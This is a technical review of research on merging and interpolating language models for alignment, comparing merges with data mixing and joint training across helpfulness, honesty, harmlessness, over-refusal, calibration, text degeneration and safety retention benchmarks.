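The overall score can be a poor guide to individual skills. DELLA-TIES gained 11.10% overall, more than any data mixture, but its HumanEval-Plus score fell from the base model's 53.05 to 49.39. It solved six fewer of the 164 programming problems than the base model, a difference that could be due to chance. But it solved fifteen fewer than the helpfulness model used in the merge, which scored 58.54.

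The choice of merging method also mattered more than the headline comparison suggests. In the published figures, only three of the twelve existing methods beat Hummer on Llama-3 and only three on Mistral, and TSVM alone beat it on both. Merging also had more chances of a lucky score, because the comparison was between the best of twelve merges and the best of three mixtures.

The published averages overstate Hummer's gain on Llama-3. They don't match the individual scores listed beside them, and recalculating from those scores reduces the gain from 10.16% to about 8.8%. Six of the twelve existing merges then beat Hummer.

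Yang and colleagues also trained models in stages, first on helpfulness and honesty data, then on helpfulness and harmlessness data, and finally on helpfulness data alone. On Llama-3, the gain was 13.00% after the second stage and 12.21% after the third. Both results beat every data mixture, and the second-stage result equals TSVM's score without any merging, so some of merging's apparent advantage may come from weaknesses in the particular mixtures. Again, nearly all of the gain was on OR-Bench.

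### Mistral gained safety and lost honesty

| Mistral model | Overall gain | Helpfulness | Honesty | Salad-Bench | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 41.70 | 62.17 | 78.07 | 74.68 |
| Separate components | – | 42.48 | 65.20 | 85.43 | 69.54 |
| Hummer (best data mixing) | 1.53% | 42.50 | 62.05 | 81.85 | 75.28 |
| Plain averaging | 0.04% | 42.35 | 60.60 | 81.51 | 72.90 |
| DELLA-TIES | 0.69% | 42.94 | 56.10 | 82.00 | 84.27 |
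| TSVM | 2.45% | 43.02 | 61.10 | 83.25 | 78.51 |
| RESM | 3.36% | 43.15 | 61.50 | 84.25 | 80.25 |

The overall gains are much smaller, partly because this base model already answered most of the OR-Bench prompts. The result for merging is in one respect more convincing than on Llama-3, because RESM beat Hummer on both harmlessness tests and would still lead overall, 3.4% to 2.2%, without OR-Bench.

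Honesty is the exception, because all thirteen merges scored below the base model's 62.17, from 56.10 for DELLA-TIES to 61.81 for Model Stock. The component model trained for honesty scored 65.20. RESM retained 94% of that score, but its share of the gain over the base model was minus 22% because it scored below the base.

The other components explain much of this. Four of the five scored below the base model on honesty, and the one trained for helpfulness and harmlessness scored 50.60. Any merge of the five therefore combined one modest improvement with four losses. The models trained on the three data mixtures also failed to improve honesty, but they scored between 61.95 and 62.05, above every merge. The fifth component gained only three points, or about fifteen prompts, so the exact share of that gain lost in merging is unreliable, although all the merges moved in the same direction.

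### Which claims survive

If "no performance loss" means no loss in the average score, the claim holds for the better merging methods on both Llama-3 and Mistral, although the average depends heavily on which tests are included. The claim that merging matches training on mixed data is partly supported. On Llama-3, the merging method RESM did better than Hummer, a mixed-data method, on honesty and over-refusal but worse on helpfulness and Salad-Bench. On Mistral, RESM did better on everything except honesty.

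Yang and colleagues acknowledge the helpfulness result on Llama-3 as a limitation. They suggest that preference datasets for honesty and harmlessness also reward helpful answers, so each model being merged has learned its own version of helpfulness, and these versions can conflict.

On Llama-3, RESM comes close to matching the component models trained for a single objective. Its lowest score relative to the component trained only for the benchmark's objective is about 97%, on HumanEval-Plus. However, it kept only 64% of the helpfulness component's improvement on that benchmark, and it lost the harmlessness component's small improvement on Salad-Bench. On Mistral, the honesty result contradicts the claim that RESM nearly matches the single-objective models.

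The merged models mostly kept the general abilities of their base models. With RESM, MMLU rose from 68.20 to 68.41 on Llama-3 and from 59.97 to 60.87 on Mistral. GSM8K rose slightly on Llama-3 and fell from 46.17 to 45.00 on Mistral. This is an easy test of whether merging preserves capabilities, though, because one pass of gentle preference training had hardly changed the knowledge of the models being merged. On Llama-3, all five scored within 0.4 points of the base model on MMLU.

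### Other comparisons with joint training

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, provide an independent check with a newer base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained separate DPO models for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness on UltraFeedback and merged them into a "DPO soup". They compared the soup with ordinary DPO on all the data pooled, and with two methods that train for several objectives at once. MODPO combines the objectives with chosen weights during training. MAH-DPO, their own method, gives one shared network a separate output layer for each objective and averages the outputs.

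| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| DPO on pooled data | 0.604 | 0.306 | 0.201 |
| DPO soup | 0.613 | 0.322 | 0.215 |
| MODPO | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.233 |
| MAH-DPO | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 |

On all three objectives, the merge scored higher than simple data mixing, which agrees with the result of Yang and colleagues, but lower than both joint training methods. Its improvement over the base model was 87% of MODPO's for helpfulness but only 40% for honesty. The scores are averages of three runs and come from trained reward models, so they don't directly measure how often an answer is true.

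Shen and colleagues then used data in which the helpfulness and honesty preferences conflict. A model trained on the pooled data learns to prefer an answer for one reason and reject it for another, without any label for which objective applies. DPO on this data scored 0.340 for helpfulness and 0.073 for honesty, far below the base model. The merged model scored 0.607 and 0.350, about level with MODPO's 0.613 and 0.339. With merging, each component model learns from consistent data before the models are combined. This is the clearest case for merging over mixing in these experiments, but MODPO's results show that joint training can also avoid the drop in scores if it keeps track of the objectives.

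*OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports results that are less favourable to merging. The base models were supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama-3 and Mistral with much room for improvement on safety. The Mistral model's harmlessness rate on AdvBench, a set of dangerous requests, was just 20%. Lin and colleagues also measured helpfulness by win rate on AlpacaEval and truthfulness by score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. They ran every experiment twice, once with helpfulness and truthfulness data from UltraFeedback and once with data from HelpSteer2.

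| Base model and data | Best merge | Best existing training method | OrthAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, UltraFeedback | 69.27 | 72.12 | 75.15 |
| Llama-3, HelpSteer2 | 70.13 | 69.92 | 75.95 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 69.00 | 69.45 | 72.93 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 67.58 | 68.49 | 73.51 |

These figures are averages of the three measures. The best merging method was TSVM on Mistral and KnOTS, which is also based on singular values, on Llama-3. Existing training methods beat merging in three of the four comparisons, two of them by less than a point. OrthAlign, which Lin and colleagues designed, beat merging in all four. It trains on one objective after another and restricts each update to directions that matter little for the earlier objectives. This is meant to prevent interference during training, whereas TSVM tries to remove it afterwards.

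The comparison is more with sequential training than with data mixing, so it is only indirect evidence about training on mixed data. It also doesn't test for over-refusal. Refusing too readily doesn't lower a model's score on AdvBench, whereas in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, most of the Llama-3 gain came from fewer refusals. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues tested RESM, so their results can't be used to check its advantage over TSVM.

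### An earlier test in six languages

An earlier study from Cohere's research group with the same main title, *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), compared merging and mixing for safety and general usefulness. It used Aya 23 8B as the base model and covered English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. The study merged a model trained only on general data with one trained only on safety data. The mixed model was trained on a combination with 15% safety data.

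They tried linear averaging, TIES, DARE with TIES, and spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP. SLERP moves from one model to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. If Ω is the angle between the two weight vectors and t runs from 0 to 1, then

merged weights = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] × weights A + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] × weights B

The table shows results after DPO. Harm reduction is the fall in harmful outputs relative to the base model, and the win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers over the base model's. Both are averages across the six languages.

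| Model | Harm reduction | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| General component | 39.2% | 70.7% |
| Safety component | 68.2% | 75.0% |
| 15% safety mix | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Linear averaging | 48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| TIES | 65.1% | 63.6% |
| DARE-TIES | 55.9% | 78.5% |

SLERP and DARE-TIES beat the mixture on both measures. When the researchers merged models after supervised fine-tuning, only SLERP beat it on both. They concluded that merging outperforms mixing, but they tried five values for the merging weights and only one mixture containing both kinds of data. A different proportion of safety data might have closed the gap.

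No merge reduced harm as much as the safety component did. SLERP left about a third more harmful outputs than that component (42.2% of the base model's, compared with 31.8%). The DPO safety component also had a higher win rate than the general component, so using it alone would have beaten the mixture on both measures. SLERP's win rate was three points higher than the safety component's, but its harm reduction was ten points smaller.

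In English, all four merges did worse than the mixture after both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, though the averages don't show this. After DPO, the mixture reduced harmful outputs by 68.8% and SLERP by 56.1%. In Hindi, SLERP did better, with a reduction of 61.1% compared with 42.7% for the mixture.

Aakanksha and colleagues varied the blend gradually through the network for every method except linear averaging, which seems a likelier reason for SLERP's success than its interpolation along an arc. The arc probably matters little because two models fine-tuned from the same base have weight vectors that point in almost the same direction, and when the angle Ω between them is very small, SLERP's formula reduces to ordinary averaging.

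A further experiment used TIES to merge six models, each trained on the 15% mixture in a different language. Merging all six reduced harm by up to 6.6% more than multilingual training and raised general performance by 3.8%. Merging only the English, French and Spanish models improved on this by about 2% on safety and 6% on general performance, which suggests that the additional languages interfered.

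Applying preference training (DPO) after merging, rather than before, recovered some safety but lost some general quality. It reduced harm by 61.2% and had a win rate of 74.0%, compared with 57.8% and 78.0% when the models were trained with DPO before merging.

### Merging models aligned by different methods

The models being merged can differ in training algorithm as well as objective. In *Is heterogeneous model soup tasty?*, Motyka, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025) aligned a 12-billion-parameter Polish model with three algorithms on the same set of more than 20,000 preference pairs. They used DPO; KTO, which can learn from unpaired good and bad answers; and ORPO, which combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning and doesn't need a frozen copy of the original model for reference.

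The models were merged in pairs, and Llama-3.1-70B judged whether each answer to 181 prompts was at least as good as a human-written one. The table shows the change in the share of answers that met this standard, in percentage points from the average of the two component models, for the two qualities that changed most. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Pair | Conciseness, linear | Conciseness, SLERP | Proactivity, linear | Proactivity, SLERP |
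|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO and DPO | −11.4 | +1.6 | −19.8 | +4.0 |
| ORPO and KTO | −1.7 | −3.1 | +6.8 | +12.6 |
| DPO and KTO | −6.3 | +8.5 | −22.2 | −11.7 |

Safety scores never changed by more than 1.5 points, which is too little to distinguish from noise with so few prompts. The losses of around 20 points in proactivity are much less likely to be noise.

SLERP makes a bigger difference here because Motyka and colleagues applied it to the task vectors, which point in quite different directions, rather than to the full weights. If two task vectors have equal length and are at right angles, their linear average is only 71% as long as either one, while SLERP's midpoint keeps the full length. Linear averaging may therefore have weakened the alignment training, and SLERP restored some of its strength. SLERP produced working models only when the researchers used linear averaging for the normalisation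 layers, which rescale the signals inside the network.

Similar task vectors didn't guarantee a good merge. DPO and KTO produced the most similar pair, but merging them reduced proactivity under both rules. Merging two DPO runs that differed only in training data order also lost about eight points with linear averaging and nine with SLERP, so differences between algorithms can't fully explain the losses.

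The average of the two components is also a lenient standard. If one scores 90 and the other 50, a merge that scores 70 matches the average, even though it scores 20 points below the better model. Motyka and colleagues found that linear merges often behaved roughly this way, with scores that moved between those of the two components as the weights changed. Since all the models were trained on the same data for the same purposes, a developer could have used the best one instead of merging. Motyka and colleagues single out two equal-weight SLERP merges that beat their better component overall, one of ORPO with KTO and the other of two ORPO runs. Both improved mainly in proactivity.

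## Can interpolating between models improve the trade-off between alignment and capability?

Moving the coefficient of a two-model merge from 0 to 1 produces a continuous range of models between the two components. Developers use this kind of interpolation to balance competing objectives by blending models trained on different rewards, and to recover abilities that alignment training damaged by blending an aligned model with its earlier version. Both kinds of blend have beaten their components on some tests. However, blending an aligned model back towards an unaligned one can also undo much of its safety and instruction-following training, and multiple-choice benchmarks often don't show the loss.

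### Blending models trained on different rewards

Reinforcement learning can serve several objectives at once if the developer adds up their rewards, with a weight for each, and trains on the total. The drawback is that every new set of weights needs another training run. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed averaging the models instead of the rewards:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the same starting model for each reward.
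2. Average the resulting weights with coefficients that add up to 1. Try several sets of coefficients on validation examples, and keep the blend that best fits the user's preferences.
3. Run that single model.

In the language experiments, they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to summarise news and Reddit posts, answer Stack Exchange questions, write film reviews and act as a general assistant. Each task had at least two reward models. For the summaries, one scored completeness and the other scored factual accuracy.

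On the two summarisation tasks, they also trained models on several weightings of the combined reward and compared the resulting curve with the one from blending. They measured the area between each curve and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news, blending scored 0.367 and combined training 0.340; on Reddit posts, they scored 1.176 and 1.186. Blending was somewhat worse on news and about equal on Reddit posts, but it needed only two training runs.

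The results outside language varied more. Rame and colleagues trained two image generators to satisfy different aesthetic reward models, and a blend with 10% or 20% of the second generator beat the first generator on its own reward model. They also trained models to locate small, medium or large objects in pictures. An equal average of these models only restored the starting model's performance, and training on the combined reward did no better.

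### Why a blend can come close to the best trade-off

Rame and colleagues rely on two hypotheses about blended models. The first is that a blend scores at least the weighted average of its components' scores on each reward. If model A scores 80 on some reward and model B scores 40, the halfway blend must score at least 60. This is stricter than a zero loss barrier as Song and Zheng define it, which requires only that the blend do no worse than the worse component. Many researchers instead measure the barrier from the average of the components' losses, which makes a zero barrier nearly the same condition as the first hypothesis. The second hypothesis is that the blends lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of models that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another.

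A model with only two weights shows when both can hold. Suppose that reward A is highest when the weights are (0, 0), reward B is highest at (10, 10), and each reward falls with the squared distance from its best setting:

reward A = 100 − 0.5 × (weight 1)² − 0.5 × (weight 2)²

reward B = 100 − 0.5 × (10 − weight 1)² − 0.5 × (10 − weight 2)²

Each component scores 100 on its own reward and 0 on the other. Their average, (5, 5), scores 75 on both, above the 50 that a straight-line trade-off would give. The average is also on the frontier, because any model off the line between A and B is further from both best settings than some model on the line.

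Now suppose that the rewards depend mainly on different weights. Reward A has a multiplier of 0.9 on weight 1 and 0.1 on weight 2, and reward B has the reverse.

| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Component B | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 75 | 75 |
| Joint training | 1 | 9 | 91 | 91 |

The average still scores 75 on both, but training on the sum of the rewards would find (1, 9), which scores 91 on both. That point isn't on the line, so no blend with a single coefficient can reach it. Fisher merging could, because it sets each weight mostly from the model that is more sensitive to it. A curve of blends can therefore look smooth and favourable but lie some way below the frontier, and only a comparison with joint training can reveal the gap.

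Rame and colleagues prove that their hypotheses hold approximately for rewards of this quadratic form, and they bound how much reward a blend can lose compared with the best model. The quadratic approximation is reasonable only while the weights stay close together, so the components need to start from the same well-pretrained model. The theory also assumes that the user's preference is a weighted sum of the training rewards, which excludes a user who wants the most helpful model that never falls below some level of safety.

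Even a blend on the frontier can fall short of what people want, because the reward models measure that imperfectly. The frontier is also specific to one training procedure, so better data or a better algorithm could produce a model that outperforms every model on it.

### Personal preferences, WARP and later work

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, used the same idea to adapt a model to individual users. They trained six versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu with reinforcement learning, on preference labels from GPT-4. The versions formed three opposing pairs: answers for a schoolchild or a PhD student, concise or thorough answers, and friendly or unfriendly answers. A user picks one option from each pair, and the method averages the three matching models.

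Jang and colleagues mainly compared the merged models with a single model trained on all eight combinations, with the user's preferences written into the prompt. The merged models won 53% of these comparisons, excluding ties, when GPT-4 judged, but only 44% when people judged. Against a model fine-tuned on good answers for all six preferences together, which is a form of data mixing, the merged models won 53% with GPT-4 as judge and 55% with people. Jang and colleagues used the same 50 prompts to choose which training checkpoints to keep and to make the final comparisons, so the results may overstate the performance of all the models trained with reinforcement learning.

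Merging did make it easier to add new styles. Adding a sassy style and a sarcastic one doubled the number of combinations to sixteen. The merged models needed two more training runs, while the rival had to be completely retrained. GPT-4 then preferred the merged models in 59% of decided comparisons. But when GPT-4 judged only which answer was more helpful overall, ordinary RLHF came first, and the merged models were about level with the original Tulu.

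*WARP* (Rame, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) builds model averaging into reinforcement learning. Training normally penalizes a model for drifting too far from the starting model. WARP instead penalizes drift from a running average of the model's own recent weights, which lets it move further. It then merges several separately trained models by applying SLERP to their task vectors. Finally, it interpolates between the merged model and the starting model, and starts the next round from a point between them. On Google's Gemma models, this gave higher rewards for the same amount of drift from the starting model. Drift is only a rough proxy for lost ability, so the result doesn't show which skills the models kept.

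Later work better supports the claim that blends are predictable than the claim that they are optimal. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation Yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, blended models tuned for different text attributes and found that changing one attribute had little effect on most others, though a few pairs were exceptions. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, found that a well-chosen interpolation between an ordinary instruction-following model and a "thinking" version could beat more elaborate merging methods on performance and efficiency.

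Plain interpolation is therefore a serious baseline for other merging methods, and Jinluan Yang and colleagues included rewarded soups among theirs. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, interpolation did less well than methods that train for several objectives at once, as the two-weight example suggests it would.

### Undoing part of alignment training

A developer usually still has the model from before alignment training, so an obvious remedy for the alignment tax is to average the two models' parameters. The aligned model gets a coefficient of λ and the earlier one gets 1 − λ, which partly reverses the changes made by alignment training.

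Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared this with other remedies in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They taught OpenLLaMA-3B to follow instructions, then aligned it for helpfulness and harmlessness by repeatedly sampling several answers, keeping the one with the highest reward and fine-tuning on it. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation steadily got worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

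Stopping the training early, penalising large weight changes, training only a small set of added weights and distilling from the earlier model all reduced these losses. Interpolation also reduced them, and it gave a better trade-off than nearly all the other methods across a range of settings. However, all of these methods, including interpolation, also lowered the reward. Lin and colleagues also tried mixing pretraining data into the alignment training, using up to four times as much pretraining data as alignment data, but interpolation still did better on two of three benchmarks.

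Their explanation is that alignment and general language tasks share low-level features, such as representations of words, and that averaging can keep the different useful features that each model may have learned. In support of this, averaging only the lower layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. Lin and colleagues therefore developed a version with a separate coefficient for each group of layers, chosen to maximise reward for a given amount of averaging. This version improved the trade-off further, including on Mistral-7B.

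Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), a team working on Alibaba's Qwen models, found the same trade-off between reward and basic abilities when they interpolated between a model's weights before and after RLHF. They then merged the earlier model into the one being trained at every step of RLHF, so that it continually steers learning.

### Calibration, and blends that beat both parents

Alignment training can also make a model overconfident. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group:

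ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) of them right. It gives the other 40 with 50% confidence and gets 20 right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. A second model also gets 65 right but gives every answer with 95% confidence, so its ECE is 0.30. The models are equally accurate, but a user can't use the second model's confidence to decide which answers to check.

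In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025; published in Findings of the ACL, July 2026), Hu, Minixhofer and Collier merged pretrained models from the Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families with their official instruction-tuned versions. They used SLERP, linear averaging or DARE-TIES, with λ between 0.1 and 0.9. They started from an earlier stage of training than Lin and colleagues, whose starting model could already follow instructions.

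The table shows the SLERP results for Gemma-3-12B. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question. IFEval tests whether answers follow checkable instructions, such as a minimum length. The MATH problems used here are the hardest in the MATH dataset.

| λ (share of the instruct model) | MMLU-Pro | ECE on MMLU-Pro | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 42.35 | 0.024 | 19.41 | 16.31 |
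| 0.2 | 43.94 | 0.125 | 26.62 | 26.59 |
| 0.4 | 44.25 | 0.219 | 40.67 | 38.75 |
| 0.5 | 44.07 | 0.265 | 47.50 | 42.98 |
| 0.7 | 43.22 | 0.352 | 55.45 | 48.49 |
| 0.9 | 41.43 | 0.430 | 76.16 | 55.06 |
| 1 (instruct) | 39.82 | 0.533 | 77.08 | 55.82 |

Every blend with λ from 0.1 to 0.7 beat both parents on MMLU-Pro. Hu and colleagues highlight gains of more than four percentage points over the instruct model, but the pretrained model was the better parent on this test, and the best blend beat it by 1.9 points. For Gemma-3-27B, the equivalent gain was 2.5 points. These gains are unlikely to be noise, because MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions. A fixed λ of 0.5 would have produced nearly all of the improvement. The results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, are less certain. Hu and colleagues report that a Llama blend scored 33.0%, against 31.5% and 29.1% for its parents, but even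 the largest version of GPQA has only 546 questions, which gives a standard error of about two points.

Hu and colleagues also report that the benefit grows with model size. That fits their Gemma results, but on MMLU-Pro the best blend of Qwen2.5-3B beat its instruct parent by 5.1 points, while the best blend of Qwen2.5-7B beat its own by only 2.8.

At λ = 0.5, Gemma-3-12B lost 30 points on IFEval and 13 on MATH (the last two columns of the table). Doing what the user asks is part of what alignment is for, so the gain on MMLU-Pro doesn't make this blend better overall. A λ of 0.9 looks much better for Gemma, but the next table shows that this doesn't extend to the other model families. Each cell gives the instruct model's score followed by the score of the SLERP blend at 0.9.

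| Model | MMLU-Pro | ECE on MMLU-Pro | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 39.8 → 41.4 | 0.53 → 0.43 | 77.1 → 76.2 | 55.8 → 55.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 47.8 → 49.8 | 0.48 → 0.34 | 80.6 → 77.6 | 63.1 → 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8 → 37.8 | 0.47 → 0.27 | 58.0 → 48.2 | 37.5 → 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1 → 45.0 | 0.45 → 0.28 | 71.4 → 56.8 | 49.0 → 35.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.7 → 37.7 | 0.19 → 0.06 | 73.0 → 39.2 | 19.9 → 15.3 |

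Mixing 10% of the pretrained model into the instruct model erased about half of Llama's gain on IFEval. Hu and colleagues highlight this blend's 51.0% score on the reasoning benchmark BBH, but the instruct model already scored 50.7%.

A developer who only wants better calibration can use temperature scaling, which is simpler. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, which lowers the model's confidence without changing which answer it ranks first. Hu and colleagues object that this needs labelled examples, cannot improve accuracy and doesn't help with open-ended writing. Interpolation did help with open-ended writing. On NoveltyBench, which measures how varied and useful a model's answers are, some blends combined the instruct model's quality with more variety. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of answers that groups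 of people give, the best blend scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 and 18.2 for the two models it combined.

### The safety cost, and the reply that the base model is public

In an appendix, Hu and colleagues tested the same kind of blends on ToxiGen, a hate speech test where higher scores are safer, and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge where lower scores are safer.

| λ | Gemma-3-12B ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B WMDP | Qwen2.5-7B ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B WMDP |
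|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruct) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

The gain on ToxiGen falls fastest near the instruct model. At λ = 0.9, Gemma kept 94% to 98% of its gain on IFEval, depending on the merging method, but only 35% of its gain on ToxiGen. A developer who tested only instruction following would miss this loss.

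Hu and colleagues reply that anyone can already download the pretrained model, which they call the "Safety Floor", and that any blend is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". Their results don't support this guarantee. All nine Qwen blends scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the pretrained model on ToxiGen, though differences of this size could be chance and neighbouring blends are not independent tests. All nine Gemma blends also scored higher on hazardous knowledge than either parent. This probably has the same cause as the MMLU-Pro gain, since a model that answers knowledge questions better will tend to answer dangerous ones better too.

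A more basic problem with the argument is that a model's danger depends on how well it does what a malicious user asks, as well as on what it knows and how toxic it is. At λ = 0.5, Gemma was no better than the pretrained model on ToxiGen but scored more than twice as high on IFEval, so it could be more useful for causing harm. The argument also addresses only whether publishing a blend adds to the risks in the world. A company that replaces its instruct model with a blend needs to know whether the blend is less safe for its users, and on ToxiGen it is.

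ToxiGen and WMDP don't directly measure whether a blend still refuses dangerous requests. The standard version of ToxiGen in the evaluation software that Hu and colleagues used has the model judge whether a statement is hateful, and WMDP is multiple-choice. Hu and colleagues warn developers to run thorough safety tests before using any such model.

### When blends produce broken text

Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) found that merging could also cause localised text degeneration, even when overall performance appeared to improve. Their paper, *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, examined merges meant to align models better with people's preferences. They used sixteen models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters and three merging methods: task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES.

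*MixCE* (2023), following earlier work, defines text degeneration as output that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a repetitive loop. An average score can hide degeneration that affects only some answers. Suppose a judge gives a model 7 out of 10 on every answer. After a merge, 95% of the answers rise to 7.5 and the other 5% become repetitive nonsense that scores 1. The average rises to about 7.2, even though 5% of the answers are now useless.

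Qing and colleagues tested both interpolation between two models and extrapolation, which sets λ above 1 to continue along the same line past the aligned model. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) recommends extrapolation as a low-compute substitute for further preference training and reports gains on the chat benchmarks AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite when they extrapolated Gemma-3-12B. Its IFEval score fell from 77.1 to 75.4 at λ = 1.1, 64.5 at 1.4 and 10.4 at 2.0, and its MATH score fell to 0.6. The results probably differ because Hu and colleagues extrapolated a larger change. They started from the pretrained model and extended everything that instruction tuning had changed, whereas *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning and extends only the small change from preference training.

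Researchers can measure repetition by counting sequences of four words, or 4-grams:

4-gram repetition = 1 − (number of different 4-grams / total number of 4-grams)

Repetition can be measured as the share of a text's 4-grams that repeat earlier ones. In "the cat sat down the cat sat down the cat sat down", five of the nine 4-grams are repeats, so the repetition is 56%. Another measure, Self-BLEU, compares a model's outputs with one another and rises as they become more similar. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) used both measures on models with layers removed and found that they don't always change with task scores. Removing one layer of a Mistral model caused a spike in degeneration without a matching drop in performance, while some Qwen and Llama models became much worse at mathematics and code but still wrote normal text. The paper studied pruned models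 rather than merged ones, but its results show why an evaluation needs to measure both degeneration and task performance.

Multiple-choice tests are particularly likely to miss degeneration. The usual scoring software gives the model a question, compares the probabilities of the listed options and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. The model doesn't write any text, so a tendency to loop in longer answers doesn't affect the score. Tests with written answers can also miss degeneration if a program only checks for the right number. *LED-Merging* (2025) describes merged models that reached the correct answer and then repeated it many times. The output of one, a Model Breadcrumbs merge of instruction, mathematics and coding models, was "practically unusable despite numerical correctness".

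Hu and colleagues' results show a similar divide. Their blends beat both parents mainly on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BBH, which their evaluation software scores by comparing listed options. On IFEval and MATH, where the model has to write its answer, nearly all the blends did worse than the instruct model. This doesn't prove that the blends wrote degenerate text, since a model can write fluently and still ignore an instruction. The NoveltyBench results also suggest that some blends wrote well.

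## Does a merged model stay as safe as its safest component?

Developers often want to merge a safe general-purpose model with a specialist that is knowledgeable but will answer almost anything. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) were the first to show systematically that popular merging methods kept the specialist's knowledge but lost much of the general model's safety. Later methods produce models much closer in safety to their safest component, though most still fall slightly short.

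### What one unsafe component does to a merge

Hammoud and colleagues merged Mistral-7B-Instruct with MAmmoTH-2-7B, a science and mathematics specialist. They also merged Llama-3-8B-Instruct with OpenBioLLM-8B, a biomedical specialist. To score safety, they gave each model 1,733 dangerous prompts from BeaverTails and counted the replies that a classifier, Llama Guard 2, labelled safe. The domain score is accuracy on exam-style questions in science or in biology and medicine.

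The table shows results for TIES with three ways of choosing its settings. Grid search tries many combinations. Evolutionary search tests a random batch of settings, then draws the next batch from near the best ones.

| Model | Mistral pair: safe replies | Mistral pair: science | Llama-3 pair: safe replies | Llama-3 pair: biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 91.5 | 49.6 | 97.9 | 68.9 |
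| Specialist | 64.8 | 53.1 | 48.3 | 71.8 |
| Merge, grid search | 72.7 | 53.7 | 89.3 | 74.1 |
| Merge, evolutionary search on domain data | 61.6 | 52.0 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| Merge, evolutionary search with safety data added | 78.1 | 54.2 | 96.0 | 73.6 |

Merging can make a model less safe than any of its components. With grid search, both merges scored higher on their subject than either component, but the Mistral merge lost 19 points of safety and the Llama-3 merge lost 9. Evolutionary search on domain data alone reduced safety further, leaving the Mistral merge less safe than MAmmoTH itself. Safety fell even further in a three-way merge of Mistral, MAmmoTH and WizardMath, which gave safe replies only 49.1% of the time, compared with 65.0% for its least safe component.

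The subtitle still overstates the results. Every merge of the Llama-3 pair scored above the midpoint of its two components' safety scores, which is about 73. Hammoud and colleagues also reported whichever merge had the highest domain accuracy, regardless of its safety, so different settings might have preserved more safety.

### Making safety part of the search

Their remedy is to treat safety as one more skill that the merge should keep:

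1. An uncensored model writes dangerous questions, and every component answers them. Llama Guard 2 picks out the refusals, and the method keeps one at random for each question.
2. Each specialist writes questions in its own field and answers them.
3. The evolutionary search looks for the settings that make the merged model most likely to give both sets of answers:

score = fit to the refusals + α × fit to the domain answers

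Raising α from the chosen value of 0.3 to 1 reduced safe replies in the Llama-3 merge from 96.0% to 88.9% without improving the merge's biology score.

Adding the safety data brought the Llama-3 merge within two points of its general model, but the Mistral merge remained 13 points short. The search adjusts only the merging settings, and it found none that combined Mistral's safety with the higher science score.

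Part of the apparent benefit of adding safety data came from fixing a poor search. When Hammoud and colleagues replaced the synthetic questions about biology with real ones, the Llama-3 merge gave 89.7% safe replies without any safety data, up from 79.8%. Adding safety data then raised this by 6.5 points, compared with 16.2 before the change. The test set and the classifier, Llama Guard 2, are public and were developed by other groups. However, Llama Guard 2 both selected the refusals for the search and graded the final models, which could favour merges that refuse in ways it recognises.

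### Adding the alignment changes at full strength

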